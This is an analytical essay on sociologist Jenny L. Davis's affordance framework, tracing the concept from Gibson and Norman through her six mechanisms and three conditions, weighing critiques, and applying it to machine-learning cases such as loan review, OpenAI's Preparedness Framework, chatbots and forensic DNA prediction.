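# Jenny L. Davis's affordance analysis as a way to critique AI design

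## What affordances are and why Davis revised the idea

Jenny L. Davis is a sociologist who studies how social forces get built into technologies, including AI systems, and how those technologies then affect people. She worked at the Australian National University from 2017 to 2024, according to her CV (2025), and now holds the Gertrude Conaway Vanderbilt Chair at Vanderbilt University. Her Vanderbilt profile also lists an honorary professorship at the Australian National University.

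*How Artifacts Afford* (MIT Press, 2020), Davis's best-known theoretical work, is about affordances, or how the features of a technology shape, but do not determine, its uses and effects. A feature is any property that a technology has or lacks, such as the height of a step or a required field in an online form. Psychologists, designers and media scholars had used the word "affordance" for decades with conflicting meanings, and Davis rebuilt the concept as a model with six mechanisms (how a technology pushes people or responds to them) and three conditions (for whom, and under what circumstances). She has since applied the model to machine learning.

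### From Gibson to Norman to media studies

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, he defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. A surface that is level, flat, wide enough and rigid affords support. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting. Knee height differs between children and adults, so a surface's measurements alone don't determine whether it affords sitting. Similarly, a person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one, because grasping depends on the cube's size relative to the hand.

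Gibson denied that this means affordances exist only in the mind of the beholder. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox invites posting only when someone has a letter to post. For Gibson, the postbox affords posting whether or not anyone wants to use it. Chemero (2024), in *Affordances*, gives the example of an apple, which still affords eating to a person who is not hungry, though not to a cat. Specialists still disagree about whether an affordance is a property of the object or a relation between object and animal.

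Two remarks in Gibson's chapter come close to Davis's later concerns. He wrote that the postbox affords mailing to a letter-writer "in a community with a postal system", so the affordance depends on an institution as well as on the physical box. He also observed that people alter their surroundings to change what those surroundings afford, and that in making life easier for themselves they have made it harder for most other animals. Davis compares groups of people rather than species.

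Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word into design with his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, later retitled *The Design of Everyday Things*. He had struggled with British taps, light switches and doors, and wanted to know how people work out what to do with an unfamiliar object. Designers eagerly adopted the term "affordance", but he thought they misused it. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999), he accepted part of the blame because he had really been writing about perceived affordances. A real affordance is an action that is possible, while a perceived affordance is an action the user believes to be possible. Gibson's own example of a person who walks into a closed glass door shows how the two can differ, since the doorway looks passable but is not. Norman argued that a designer who draws a button on a computer screen has not added an affordance,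 because the user could already click anywhere. The drawing only shows the user, by convention, where a click will do something.

McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, observed that Norman had changed Gibson's meaning, partly on purpose and partly without saying so. The change also made the designer central. In an interview with Kevin Laddapong about the book, Davis says Norman cast the designer as a psychologist whose task is to communicate to users how they ought to use a thing. That aim is sensible for a door, but it leaves open who decides what the proper use is and what happens to people the designer did not have in mind.

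According to Davis, the concept of affordances "exploded" from the early 2000s, as communication scholars tried to keep up with digital technology. It appealed to them because it let them give weight to a platform's design without implying that the design controlled its users. But scholars did not agree on what the word meant. Bucher and Helmond (2017), in *The Affordances of Social Media Platforms*, set out five ways scholars had conceived of it. Evans, Pearce, Vitak and colleagues (2017), in *Explicating Affordances*, reviewed 82 works on communication and found three recurring problems: authors described an affordance without engaging with earlier work on the same one, listed affordances without developing them, and applied the word to things that did not fit any commonly accepted definition.

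Evans and colleagues answered with a test. An affordance must not be a feature, must not be an outcome (what happens when someone uses a technology or is subject to it), and must vary by degree. On a staircase, for example, the height of each step is a feature, and it is the same for everybody. Arriving on the upper floor is an outcome, which either happens or does not. The affordance is how easily the steps let a particular person climb. The same stairs may be easy for an adult, hard for a toddler and impossible for someone in a wheelchair.

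The test helps critics of design avoid two mistakes. An analyst who treats the feature as the affordance has no reason to ask whom the stairs suit. One who treats the outcome as the affordance assumes, without showing it, that the design determines what people do.

### Three faults, and a proposal to drop the word

Davis and James Chouinard started from that test in *Theorizing Affordances* (2016). (The article's issue is dated 2016 but its copyright is 2017, which is why it appears to predate work it draws on.) They found three faults in earlier work.

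The first was confusion over definitions. They deliberately did not add another, because they thought the field had enough and needed authors to state one and keep to it. They adopted the definition from Evans and colleagues and turned to how affordances work.

Their second complaint was that studies tended to rely on a false binary, in which a technology either affords an action or does not. Davis had come to this problem in a classroom, as she recounted in a 2015 post on The Society Pages, a sociology site. A student asked her about the difference between a wooden privacy fence and a rope strung around a perimeter. He pointed out that both afford keeping people off the property, but they do it differently. Anyone can step over the rope, while the fence takes some climbing. A list of what each barrier affords would miss this difference in force, because both would have the same entry.

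The third fault was the assumption of a uniform user. Gibson and Norman had both defined affordances as relations between a thing and a particular creature, but researchers who applied the concept usually wrote as though all users were the same. Davis's 2015 post could be criticized for this too, since it graded the force of a design without saying which users were subject to it. Nathan Jurgenson, a social theorist who had written with her before, asked in the comments on the day it appeared for whom a request is only a request, and not a demand. The three conditions in the article with Chouinard provide an answer. By the time of *How Artifacts Afford* (2021), according to Kozlowska's summary of the book, Davis was concentrating on two problems, the binary and the universal user.

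Zach Kaiser, who teaches design at Michigan State University, told a story on a panel about the book that illustrates the third fault. One of his students was planning a future of self-driving cars, which she saw as a natural and welcome next step from Uber, the ride-hailing service she used. When he asked what would happen to the drivers, she was surprised to find that she had no answer. Uber's app affects riders and drivers differently, and someone who has only used it as a rider can easily mistake the rider's side for the whole. This is a teacher's anecdote about one student, but Davis and Chouinard found the same mistake in the scholarly literature.

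Martin Oliver, a researcher in educational technology, argued in *The Problem with Affordance* (2005) that scholars should abandon the term because it had taken on too many meanings to be useful for analysis. Davis linked to his article in her 2015 post but argued that the term's place "remains essential". She saw no good substitute for a term that lets analysts say a technology has real effects without saying that it determines them. The concept was imprecise about how strongly a technology affects people and how that varies from person to person, and a model could add that precision.

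Oliver was right about the confusion, and it has persisted since Davis revised the concept. Ronzhyn, Cardenal and Batlle Rubio (2023), in *Defining affordances in social media research*, still found the concept blurred, and *Reconsidering a multivalent concept* (2023) reported inconsistent terms and neglect of the relation between user and technology. Davis's reply to Oliver does not depend on ending that confusion, because an author who defines the word and sticks to the definition can use it well however loosely others use it. The fair test of her version is whether it helps an analyst notice things about a particular design that they would otherwise miss.

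### Values in design

Accounting for degrees of force and differences between users would make the concept of affordances more accurate, but Davis adds a premise to make it critical as well. She told Laddapong that her book starts from the assumption that technologies embody human values and affect social relations. The framework does not prove this assumption, but it directs the analyst to ask whose interests a design represents and which existing social patterns it maintains.

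The premise lies between two positions that Davis rejects. One is technological determinism, the view that technologies themselves drive what people and societies do. In a 2015 post, Davis finds a tendency toward it in the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who warned that media could become "prisons without walls", and in actor-network theory, a school of sociology that counts objects as well as people among the actors in any event. The other is radical constructivism, the view that a technology is whatever people make of it. Its popular form is the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Davis agrees with the determinists that technologies push, guide and sometimes trap their users, but holds that people make technologies and can work around them.

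Davis calls the middle position "materialized action", a term she takes from the psychologist Ernst Schraube. According to a 2012 post on The Society Pages, Schraube developed the idea in a 2009 essay by combining two theories, each of which made up for what the other lacked. From Klaus Holzkamp's critical psychology he took the idea that a made object carries the needs and purposes of its makers. From actor-network theory he took the idea that objects act back on people. The post gives the example of roads, which people built because they needed to work, trade and meet across a spread-out landscape. The asphalt and bridges carry those purposes. Once the roads exist, families can live in suburbs far from relatives and shops, but they also need a car or a bus pass. Schraube added that objects always carry something unplanned too, and that their most powerful effects are often unintended. On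 this view, a critic can hold people responsible for a technology without showing that they intended everything it does.

The most famous example in the field comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), in which the political theorist Langdon Winner described the overpasses above Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, the official behind much of New York's public building, had built them unusually low, so that cars could pass underneath but buses could not. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses did this to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from places such as the public park at Jones Beach. On Winner's account, the overpasses would continue to exclude people after Moses died.

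Historians and sociologists have since challenged the story. Bernward Joerges argued in 1999 that parkway rules already excluded buses and commercial traffic, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out, and that there were other ways to reach the beach. In the same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper pointed to a timetable for buses that ran to Jones Beach. The evidence about Moses's motive comes largely from his aide Sidney Shapiro, who told Caro that Moses had wanted something more permanent than a rule, because a later government could change a law more easily than raise a bridge. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridge clearances and found that they averaged about nine feet on Moses's Southern State Parkway, roughly a foot lower than on comparable parkways in Westchester County. This makes the story more plausible than its harshest critics allowed,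 but it does not establish what Moses was thinking, and the claim that the bridges alone kept people from the beach looks weak.

Davis and Chouinard also use the bridges, but their version depends less on the history. In their terms, the bridges refuse passage to buses but let small vehicles through, and so discourage people who rely on public transport from reaching certain places. Checking this requires the heights of the bridges and the buses, and some knowledge of who rides buses and what other routes they have, but not Moses's motives. The timetable does count against the strong form of the claim, but "discourage" is a matter of degree, and a longer or more awkward route is enough to discourage people.

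The half of Davis's premise about embodied values is harder to separate from the makers. The bridges would be poor evidence that every harmful design hides a harmful intention, and Winner did not claim that. He noted that buildings and buses had shut out disabled people mostly through long neglect rather than deliberate exclusion. Neglect also expresses values, because it shows whose needs counted to the planners.

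Davis's warning that "if left unchecked, technologies will arc toward privilege and normality", which Kozlowska quotes from the book, makes most sense in this light. This can happen without anyone intending it. For decades manufacturers sold "flesh-coloured" bandages that matched pale skin, presumably without deciding to exclude other customers. They had a normal customer in mind and did not check whom they had left out. No set of examples can show that the warning holds for all technologies, so it is better treated as a reason to look for such exclusions than as a finding. Davis would have developers look before they build, by stating which social goods a system should encourage and then identifying the groups to whom it would refuse them.

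## The six mechanisms and three conditions

Davis first sketched the model in a February 2015 post on The Society Pages. That version had four mechanisms (request, demand, allow and encourage) and no conditions. It included discouraging only as the other side of encouraging, and it had no category for a design that blocks an action outright. *Theorizing Affordances*, her article with Chouinard, added "discourage", "refuse" and the three conditions, and *How Artifacts Afford* keeps the same set.

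The verbs are shorthand for how a feature affects someone's choices. Although they make objects sound like people, Davis and Chouinard trace demands and refusals back to the people who designed and programmed the object.

### How a technology pushes and responds

In the article, requests and demands are "bids", in which the technology pushes a person in some direction, whether or not the person wanted to go there. Encouraging, discouraging and refusing are responses to something the person already wants to do. Allowing is neutral and applies to both bids and responses. The examples in the table all come from the article, so they describe the apps as they worked when it was published.

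| Mechanism | Direction | What the technology does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Bid | Pushes toward one course of action but leaves plausible ways around it | A speed bump makes fast driving uncomfortable, but drivers can still speed |
| Demand | Bid | Makes its use depend on meeting a condition | Facebook's registration page did not proceed until the user chose a gender |
| Encourage | Response | Makes one line of action easier or more appealing than others | A large dinner plate supposedly leads people to eat more |
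| Discourage | Response | Leaves an action available, but only with real effort | Hotline, a dating app, required matched users to phone each other, which got in the way of impulsive choices |
| Refuse | Response | Makes an action unavailable | Some cars will not lock while they are in park with the engine on and the key in the ignition |
| Allow | Both | Leaves an action open, indifferent to whether or how anyone takes it | Snapchat left users to decide which filter suited a picture and who should see it |

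Users can get around even the strongest mechanisms, "demand" and "refuse". Facebook users could pick a gender that contradicted how they presented themselves, and Twitter users got around the 140-character limit by posting a series of tweets. A car may refuse to start without its key, but it only discourages an experienced thief, who can rewire the ignition. "Demand" and "refuse" therefore mean only that a workaround takes unusual knowledge or effort.

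The meaning of "allow" has shifted a little. In the 2015 post, a technology allowed an act if it permitted the act with indifference "or even disapproval". Davis's example was a Keurig coffee machine, which lets people run water through the same pod twice although nothing about the machine invites them to. The later article removed disapproval from the definition, leaving only indifference.

One object usually works through several mechanisms at once. Davis and Chouinard give the example of an online form in which red stars mark the required fields. The form requests all the information, demands the starred items, refuses to let the applicant continue without them, and allows any font. An analyst can describe the rule about starred items as a demand, starting from what the form asks of the applicant, or as a refusal, starting from the applicant's wish to reach the next page. "Request" and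 "encourage" can likewise describe the same feature. A car's persistent ding requests that people buckle their seatbelts, and encourages those who already want to travel safely.

### How the mechanism changes with the person

Perception is what a person knows about a technology's functions. Gmail had an unsend function, but for a long time it was several clicks deep in the advanced settings, and neither Davis nor Chouinard knew about it. In their terms, Gmail allowed some people to take back an e-mail but refused the two of them, and demanded that whatever they sent arrive. Google later moved the function to the primary settings, and they suggest this could be read as a shift from discouraging to allowing.

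Gibson would have said that a function exists whether or not the user knows about it. Davis and Chouinard count ignorance of a function as a form of refusal. This makes the model more sensitive to differences between users, but "refuse" now covers both a function that someone has never heard of and one that is locked. These problems need different fixes, so an analyst has to record which condition failed as well as the mechanism. More knowledge can also weaken a mechanism. A sign warning that a fence is electric demands that people stay away, but it only requests this of someone who has watched cows touch the fence safely.

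Dexterity is whether a person is physically and mentally able to use a function. A wheelchair user can see what stairs are for, but the stairs refuse them access to the next floor. The same stairs encourage, or at least allow, people who walk to use the whole building. Dexterity also includes skill. A location-based app may request that users share where they are, but for someone who cannot work the privacy settings, the request becomes a demand.

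The third condition, cultural and institutional legitimacy, is whether social norms and institutions support a person's use of the technology. If two people both know what a car does and are able to drive it, the car allows or even encourages the one with a licence to drive, and refuses or at least discourages the other. Legal permission may not be enough. Many American women born before the 1950s knew what cars did and were physically and legally able to drive, but the culture around cars, including jokes about women drivers, discouraged them. A substantial number never learned, or drove only when they had to.

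The licence example stretches the idea of what an object does. An ordinary car starts for anyone with the key, and the law bars unlicensed drivers from using it. Davis and Chouinard can still say that the car refuses, because they treat an affordance as a relation between the object, the person and the society around them. That is defensible as theory, but anyone who wants to change the outcome needs to know which of the three the refusal comes from, since a carmaker cannot rewrite licensing law.

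Davis and Chouinard call each condition "necessary but insufficient" for discerning how a technology affords. Someone may know that the unsend function exists but be unable to navigate the settings. Someone else may understand cars and be able to drive, but have no licence. An analyst who checked only perception would get both cases wrong. The phrase works less well as a claim about what people can do, because some people drive without licences.

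The conditions influence one another. Norms affect what people learn about and practise, so in a culture that treats computing as masculine, women may end up with less knowledge and skill. Similarly, a middle-class young person in a Western country may find it easier than a grandparent to understand what a smartphone can do. An analyst who finds that someone lacks a skill may therefore still need to find the cause. The same conditions apply to uses the designer did not intend. Video-game players use cheat codes because they know about them, can enter them, and belong to communities that accept the practice.

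### From model to procedure

Put to work on a particular design, the model becomes a short routine:

1. Name the feature, as something the technology has or lacks.
2. Name a person, and the setting in which that person meets the feature.
3. Ask whether the person knows about the function, is able to use it, and has the support of norms and institutions in using it.
4. Name the resulting mechanism, along with the condition that explains it.
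5. Repeat for a person in a different position.

The article supplies the third step almost ready-made, as a chain of questions, and the last step is what answers "for whom".

Suppose a public library's online membership form requires a mobile number. The field demands a number from a student with a phone, and she types it in without much thought. A retired man who has only a landline sees the same red star and can type as well as she can, but he has no mobile number to enter, so the form refuses to let him join. If a librarian will sign him up on paper, the form only discourages him, because he can still join by making a trip. The field is the same in all three cases. An analyst who asked only whether the form affords joining the library would say yes and miss the man's problem.

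This example also exposes a gap in the model. The man has the knowledge and ability to join, and no norm or rule against it, but he lacks a phone. None of the three conditions clearly covers money or equipment, so the analyst has to stretch one of them, perhaps by treating the library's assumption that everybody has a mobile as a lack of institutional support. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons, stretches dexterity instead, to include internet connection problems.

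### Whether two analysts would agree

If analysts can place the same obstacle under different conditions, they can presumably disagree about mechanisms too. A reader commenting on Davis's 2015 post on The Society Pages asked whether there was any realistic objective standard for deciding which category an affordance belongs to.

Davis and Chouinard largely concede the point. They say the boundaries between mechanisms are porous, so that a hard request may feel like a demand and a faint allowance may seep into discouragement. They call the mechanisms a "theoretical scaffold", not an inherent feature of the world, and even list "divergent readings of a situation" among the reasons a label might change.

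I think this reply is adequate for some disagreements and not for others.

Under the model, a label should change when the person or the setting changes, as it does with the library form. If two analysts disagree about the same person and setting, the label partly reflects the analyst. Some of these disagreements are harmless, since "demand" and "refuse" can describe one required field equally well. A disagreement between "request" and "demand" matters more, because the model is meant to capture how strongly a technology pushes its users.

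Wilburn, Oswald and colleagues (2025) measured how often coders agreed on categories of well-being, but not on the six mechanisms. They interviewed 20 students at an American university about how they travelled to campus, and linked each of 233 remarks about well-being to one of the mechanisms. For the well-being categories, two coders worked separately and compared results until they averaged 80% agreement across five transcripts. For the mechanisms, one coder went through all the remarks and the team then settled the labels by discussion.

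The team also had to decide whether a car demands a key or refuses to start without one, and they made a rule to go by what the designer intended. This rule probably makes coding more consistent, but it conflicts with the purpose of the model, which is to describe what a design does to different people, including those the designer never considered. The conflict did not arise in the study because the team left the three conditions for future work.

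The team also used "allow" more loosely than Davis and Chouinard, who had applied it to actions that a person can choose whether to take. For example, the team coded walking over a crosswalk as allowing physical danger from cars. In the study's totals, "allow" tied with "demand" for the most negative remarks, at 41 each. With a stricter reading of "allow", its total might have been quite different.

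Cooper and Zafiroglu report no agreement test for the mechanisms either. They treat the mechanisms as a tool for critical analysis, not a taxonomy, because they argue that each one may reveal a different aspect of the same feature. This defence is reasonable when a critic gives reasons for each label, because readers can dispute the reasons. It is weaker for studies that count labels, where readers see mostly totals. A proper test would not be hard to run. Several analysts would independently code the same features for the same described people, then report how often they agreed on the strength of the push and, separately, on its direction.

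### The plate-size study

People could agree on a label and still be wrong, because saying that an object "encourages" an action is a claim about cause and effect. For example, Davis and Chouinard write that diners eat more from large plates and are more satisfied with less food from small ones, citing a 2006 paper by Wansink, van Ittersum and Painter.

That paper, *Ice cream illusions bowls, spoons, and self-served portion sizes* (2006), tested bowls and scoops. At an ice cream social, 85 nutrition experts received a smaller or larger bowl and a smaller or larger scoop. Those with the larger bowl served themselves 31% more ice cream. Those with the larger scoop served themselves 14.5% more, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.10). The abstract gives no figures for how much people ate or how satisfied they were. Even taken at face value, the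 paper gives little support to the claim about plates.

In September 2018 the JAMA journals retracted six papers by Brian Wansink, the lead author of the ice cream paper, and Cornell University found that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting research data, according to the reports collected with Retraction Watch's *The Top 10 Retractions of 2018*. He admitted mistakes but denied fraud. Yeager's *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher* put the total at 13 retractions that month, and Retraction Watch later reported two more. The PubMed record of the ice cream paper shows no retraction.

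None of this settles whether plate size matters. *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false*, an article in The Conversation by an author of a meta-analysis on the question, argues that other researchers have replicated the effect. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, doubling the plate size raised consumption by 40% on average, but only when people served themselves. The author disclosed that Wansink co-edited the journal issue that published the meta-analysis.

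The better evidence is less favourable. In *Plate size and food consumption*, Kosīte, König and colleagues (2019) reported the first preregistered trial, whose plan was published before data collection. They randomly gave 134 adults a 23 cm or a 29 cm plate and let them serve themselves lunch. The large-plate group ate 644 kcal on average and the small-plate group 625 kcal, a 3% difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also noted that three of the four studies with large effects in the most recent meta-analysis came from Wansink's laboratory. In an accompanying editorial, *Smaller dishware to reduce energy intake*, Olstad and Collins (2019) concluded that earlier research may have exaggerated the potential of behavioural nudges more generally.

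Davis and Chouinard reasoned that people with small plates face the hurdle of getting a second serving. In the trial, however, the small-plate group took an average of 1.8 helpings and the large-plate group 1.7, which is not a clear difference, and both groups served themselves similar amounts overall. A small to medium effect in either direction remains possible, so the claim that large plates encourage eating is unproven rather than refuted. The definition of "encourage" doesn't depend on that claim, but an analyst who applies the label to a design needs some evidence of how people respond to the design, or should present the label as a hypothesis.

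### Roles and scripts

Another criticism is that Davis and Chouinard use one concept to cover too much. In *Affordance, Role, and Script as Complementary Concepts of Artefact-User Interaction* (*Science & Technology Studies*), Schulz-Schaeffer names them among the scholars who have widened "affordance" to include individual perceptions, abilities and social positions. He would reserve the word for general possibilities that rest on common features and common knowledge, such as a bowl's capacity to hold liquids, and use the concepts of script and role for the rest.

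A script is a particular course of action that an object and its user carry out together. His example is an egg separator made of a silicone bulb with a small opening. The cook squeezes the bulb, holds the opening over a yolk and lets go, and the bulb sucks up the yolk. Squeezing again releases it. Someone who had never seen the device might work out that it is for squeezing, but would have trouble guessing the rest. Davis's mechanisms can label each moment in this sequence but don't describe the sequence as a whole.

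A role is a set of behaviours that people in other positions expect. Schulz-Schaeffer uses the sociologist Madeleine Akrich's example of an electricity meter that customers could deactivate by tapping it, which let them use electricity without paying. The company expected a tamper-proof meter. The customers probably cared more that the meter was accurate and that the company could not use it to overcharge them. These expectations come from the relation between seller and buyer, which existed long before the meter.

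Davis's model captures part of this. The meter allows customers unbilled use and refuses the company reliable billing. But these are two separate entries, and neither describes the conflict between the parties or shows who has the power to settle it. Schulz-Schaeffer's account of smart meters in Germany shows why that matters. The technology had existed for years, but the first smart meter was not certified until the end of 2018, after the national agency for IT security had specified and approved how the devices should work. Inspecting the meter's features would not have revealed this. When several parties depend on the same system, an analyst should therefore also record what they expect of one another and who can enforce those expectations.

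Schulz-Schaeffer's case for narrowing "affordance" is weaker, at least for Davis's purposes. A concept limited to what large populations find easy to understand and use would describe stairs as they are for people who climb them easily. Wheelchair users would be exceptions to the affordance, whereas Davis and Chouinard designed the conditions to include such users in the analysis. An analyst can keep Davis and Chouinard's broader concept and still borrow scripts and roles from Schulz-Schaeffer.

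## Applying the framework to machine learning

Machine-learning systems derive their rules from data, so their makers don't write each one by hand. Davis had begun applying her framework to AI by August 2021, when she gave a talk called *Technological Affordances in Human-AI Interaction* for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *'Affordances' for Machine Learning*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Davis (2022) moved from a critical analysis of a single system to imagining how it could be remade. She gave the same title to her 2023 paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The paper illustrates the framework with three cases, from work, policing and housing justice.

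### From principles to practice

The paper addresses what Davis calls the principles-to-practice gap, in which "careful codes and commitments dissipate on their way to practical application". An engineer can't work out from a principle such as fairness or human oversight which fields to make compulsory or what should happen by default, but somebody has to decide these things before the system can run. Davis turns to design studies because scholars there already examine choices at this level of detail and how they affect people. She wants practitioners to replace general claims about a system with an account of how each technical choice works, and for whom.

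A bank could describe any of three designs as human oversight of the software that scores its loan applications. In the first, the software sends out rejections by itself and staff can reopen a case if they want to, so the design allows review. In the second, a staff member sees the score beside a rejection letter that is ready to send, and needs one click to agree but a page of typing to disagree, so the design discourages disagreement. In the third, no letter goes out until the staff member has written a reason. This design demands a reason, although a hurried employee can paste in the same sentence every time.

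An engineer who wants to keep the bank's promise can use these distinctions to choose a design. If the bank made the promise only for show, the distinctions will not persuade it to follow through, but they may help outsiders prove that the promise was insincere.

### A safety policy as the artifact

Davis and five co-authors have since used the framework in that second way, to analyse a document instead of a machine. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025) examines the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on preparing for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

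The researchers first compared the risks that OpenAI's policy prioritises with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They found that the policy does not demand evaluation in any category. It requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18.

They then went through the policy's provisions for three decision-makers: the chief executive (or a designee), an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under one provision, leadership can make decisions without the advisory group's participation. This allows the chief executive to bypass the group's advice and refuses the group any means of blocking the decision. Someone who knew only that an expert group oversees the policy could easily miss this. It is the study's best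 demonstration of why an analyst should label the same feature separately for different people.

The main finding, that the policy demands nothing, is less informative than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues reason partly that the policy is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but on that argument no written policy could demand anything, however strict its wording. They also define demands and refusals as mechanisms that nobody can work around, whereas Davis and Chouinard had accepted that people sometimes work around them. By the same PDF argument, the policy should also be unable to refuse the advisory group anything. The refusal makes sense only because the chief executive has authority over the group with or without the document. That authority is a matter of institutional legitimacy, the third of Davis's conditions, but the study's tables assign mechanisms and omit the conditions.

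The researchers also find that the policy "encourages" OpenAI to deploy systems with a "Medium" capability for severe harm. As evidence, they note that OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" from the policy because those levels had played no operational part in its work. Dropping a category looks more like allowing deployment than encouraging it. They also cite OpenAI's release of its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. That release shows OpenAI was already willing to deploy such a system, but it happened in 2024, before this version of the policy existed, so the new wording cannot have led to it.

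The third finding, that the policy allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous systems, has firmer support in the text. The board's committee can review such decisions, and the board may reverse them. Coggins and colleagues discount this check because, they say, the chief executive co-leads the committee. But they rely on OpenAI's 2024 announcement that it had formed the committee, and he left the committee that September, before this version of the policy appeared. They also say the policy is especially permissive if a competitor has already released something comparable. Their main text is harsher on this point than their endnote, which quotes OpenAI's conditions. The company may lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI itself judges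 whether it has met these conditions.

The researchers call their method replicable, but they report no test of whether separate coders would choose the same labels. Such a test would help, as the dispute over the label "encourages" shows. Readers can at least check the labels themselves, because the researchers print the policy's wording beside each one.

### Outputs that change

A policy document stays the same until someone revises it. So did the library's online form, which had the same required field for everyone, though the people filling it in differed. With machine learning, the analyst can't rely on this consistency. A bank that retrains its loan model on newer data may give the same applicant a different answer without changing the screen. Two people who type the same question into a chatbot may get different replies, and if they do, they haven't used quite the same feature.

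The analyst can start by identifying as features the parts that people chose and that stay fixed between retrainings, such as the input fields, the cut-off score and the buttons. A single output is closer to an outcome. A model's tendencies are harder to classify. If a loan model usually rejects applicants who recently moved house, it seems reasonable to call that tendency a feature, provided that the analyst measures it over many cases and records the model version, since the label may not hold for the next version.

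Measuring the tendency does not show how it affects people. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, examine this problem in AI-generated images and stories, which they think can widen or narrow what people imagine they could become. They cite research in which statistical disparities in how AI portrays social groups did not reliably predict the effect on individuals' beliefs. The effect depended on who the individuals were and what attitudes they already held. Testing only a model's outputs therefore misses part of the harm, so Fazelpour and Magnani use Davis's question of "for whom and under what circumstances" to account for the users.

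They also distinguish between an affordance, a person's perception of it, and the decision to act on it. Microsoft Excel may let an expert programmer develop software, but a novice would not see that possibility. A website visitor may see that a cookie notice is designed to make people accept everything, and still reject the optional cookies. Davis and Chouinard count ignorance of a function as a refusal, but an analyst who used this distinction would not have to.

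Conversations with AI systems can also be harder to examine than advertisements, which anyone can look at and argue about. Fazelpour and Magnani point out that exchanges with AI are often private and adapted to the individual. An outside critic may never see the output that affected someone. However, *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes popular chatbots as giving similar responses to the same query because their makers use overlapping training data and similar methods. If that is right, a critic can learn a good deal about a chatbot's tendencies by sampling its replies, at least where personalisation is light.

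The same paper argues that chatbots give users an illusion of high agency. Most barely constrain what a user can type, so in Davis's terms the text box allows almost anything. But chatbots rarely indicate that their replies are open to debate. They often end by offering several next steps, which amounts to a request to choose one. Even a reply with references can contain errors that users struggle to detect.

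These errors complicate the condition of perception, by which Davis and Chouinard meant knowledge of a technology's functions. A chatbot user can know every function and still not know whether an answer is true. For chatbots, then, perception has to include some sense of when the outputs are reliable, which even experts may lack for a particular answer.

A user's circumstances can matter as much as their knowledge. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) applies Davis's framework to three parts of an interface: the display of the model's output, explanations and performance figures, and the controls through which users respond. Its examples of conditions include the user's technical literacy and whether the setting is high-pressure. Time pressure does not clearly fit any of Davis's three conditions, although one could count it under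 dexterity because it limits what someone can do at that moment. A nurse with only two minutes may know how to open an explanation of a risk score but is unlikely to read it.

### People who never operate the system

The loan applicant never uses the bank's software. She is a decision subject, a person whom a system scores, ranks or monitors whether or not that person operates it. Davis and Chouinard defined perception and dexterity for people who are trying to use something, so it is not obvious how either condition applies to an applicant who may not even know that software scored her.

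Police work provides a harder case. Conventional forensic DNA testing examines short tandem repeats, which are short DNA sequences repeated a different number of times in different people. It establishes identity by comparing a sample with a known profile. *Massively parallel sequencing and the emergence of forensic genomics* (2017) anticipated that newer sequencing would extend forensic analysis to other purposes, including predicting ancestry and appearance. The Australian Federal Police's *Advanced technology allows AFP to predict criminal profiles from DNA* announced such a system, which predicts gender, ancestry and eye colour from DNA left at a crime scene. The police expected to add hair colour within months. The system predicts ancestry by comparing the sample with a reference library of three ancient population groups.

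The older test refuses any further lead to an investigator who has a sample but no matching profile. The newer one allows a search for people of a certain description, and probably encourages it, since a detective with no other leads has little reason to ignore a prediction. The choice of three reference groups limits what the system can report about a person's ancestry, whatever their family history. The Australian Federal Police say ancestry prediction may help to exclude people from an investigation. That would benefit anyone who doesn't fit the description, but people who do may attract attention they would otherwise have escaped.

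Some vendors go further and predict faces. The Intercept (2025) reported that Parabon NanoLabs, a Virginia company, had become a prominent supplier of DNA-based predictions of appearance to police agencies. Walsh, a researcher in the field, told the outlet that predicting a person's face was scientifically premature, adding, "We can't even do a nose right now." A picture of a face gives detectives more to act on than an eye colour does, so it could influence them more strongly even though the science behind it is weaker. The label "encourage" describes only that influence, not how well the science supports the prediction.

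A man may fit the prediction but have nothing to do with the crime. He has not requested anything from the system, and it has not prompted him to do anything, so neither a bid nor a response describes his position. One solution is to apply the conditions to what he might do about the system, by asking whether he knows that the police used it, whether he could understand and challenge the prediction, and whether a court or complaints body would hear him. If he doesn't know, the system refuses him a challenge, in the broad sense in which Gmail once refused Davis an unsend button. The answers are useful because they point to different remedies. Notice would help if he doesn't know about the system, expert assistance if he can't understand or challenge the prediction, and a right of appeal if nobody would hear him.

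But the man's trouble began before he had any reason to complain. Davis's later wording allows for this, since she now writes that technologies request, demand or refuse "technical and social outcomes" as well as actions. She also told Laddapong that the framework can map "flow-on social effects" along with a technology's direct functions. Speaking of outcomes this way risks blurring the line between affordance and outcome that Davis and Chouinard took from Evans and colleagues. An analyst who says a system "demands" that a group face more police questioning may forget to check whether detectives actually followed its predictions.

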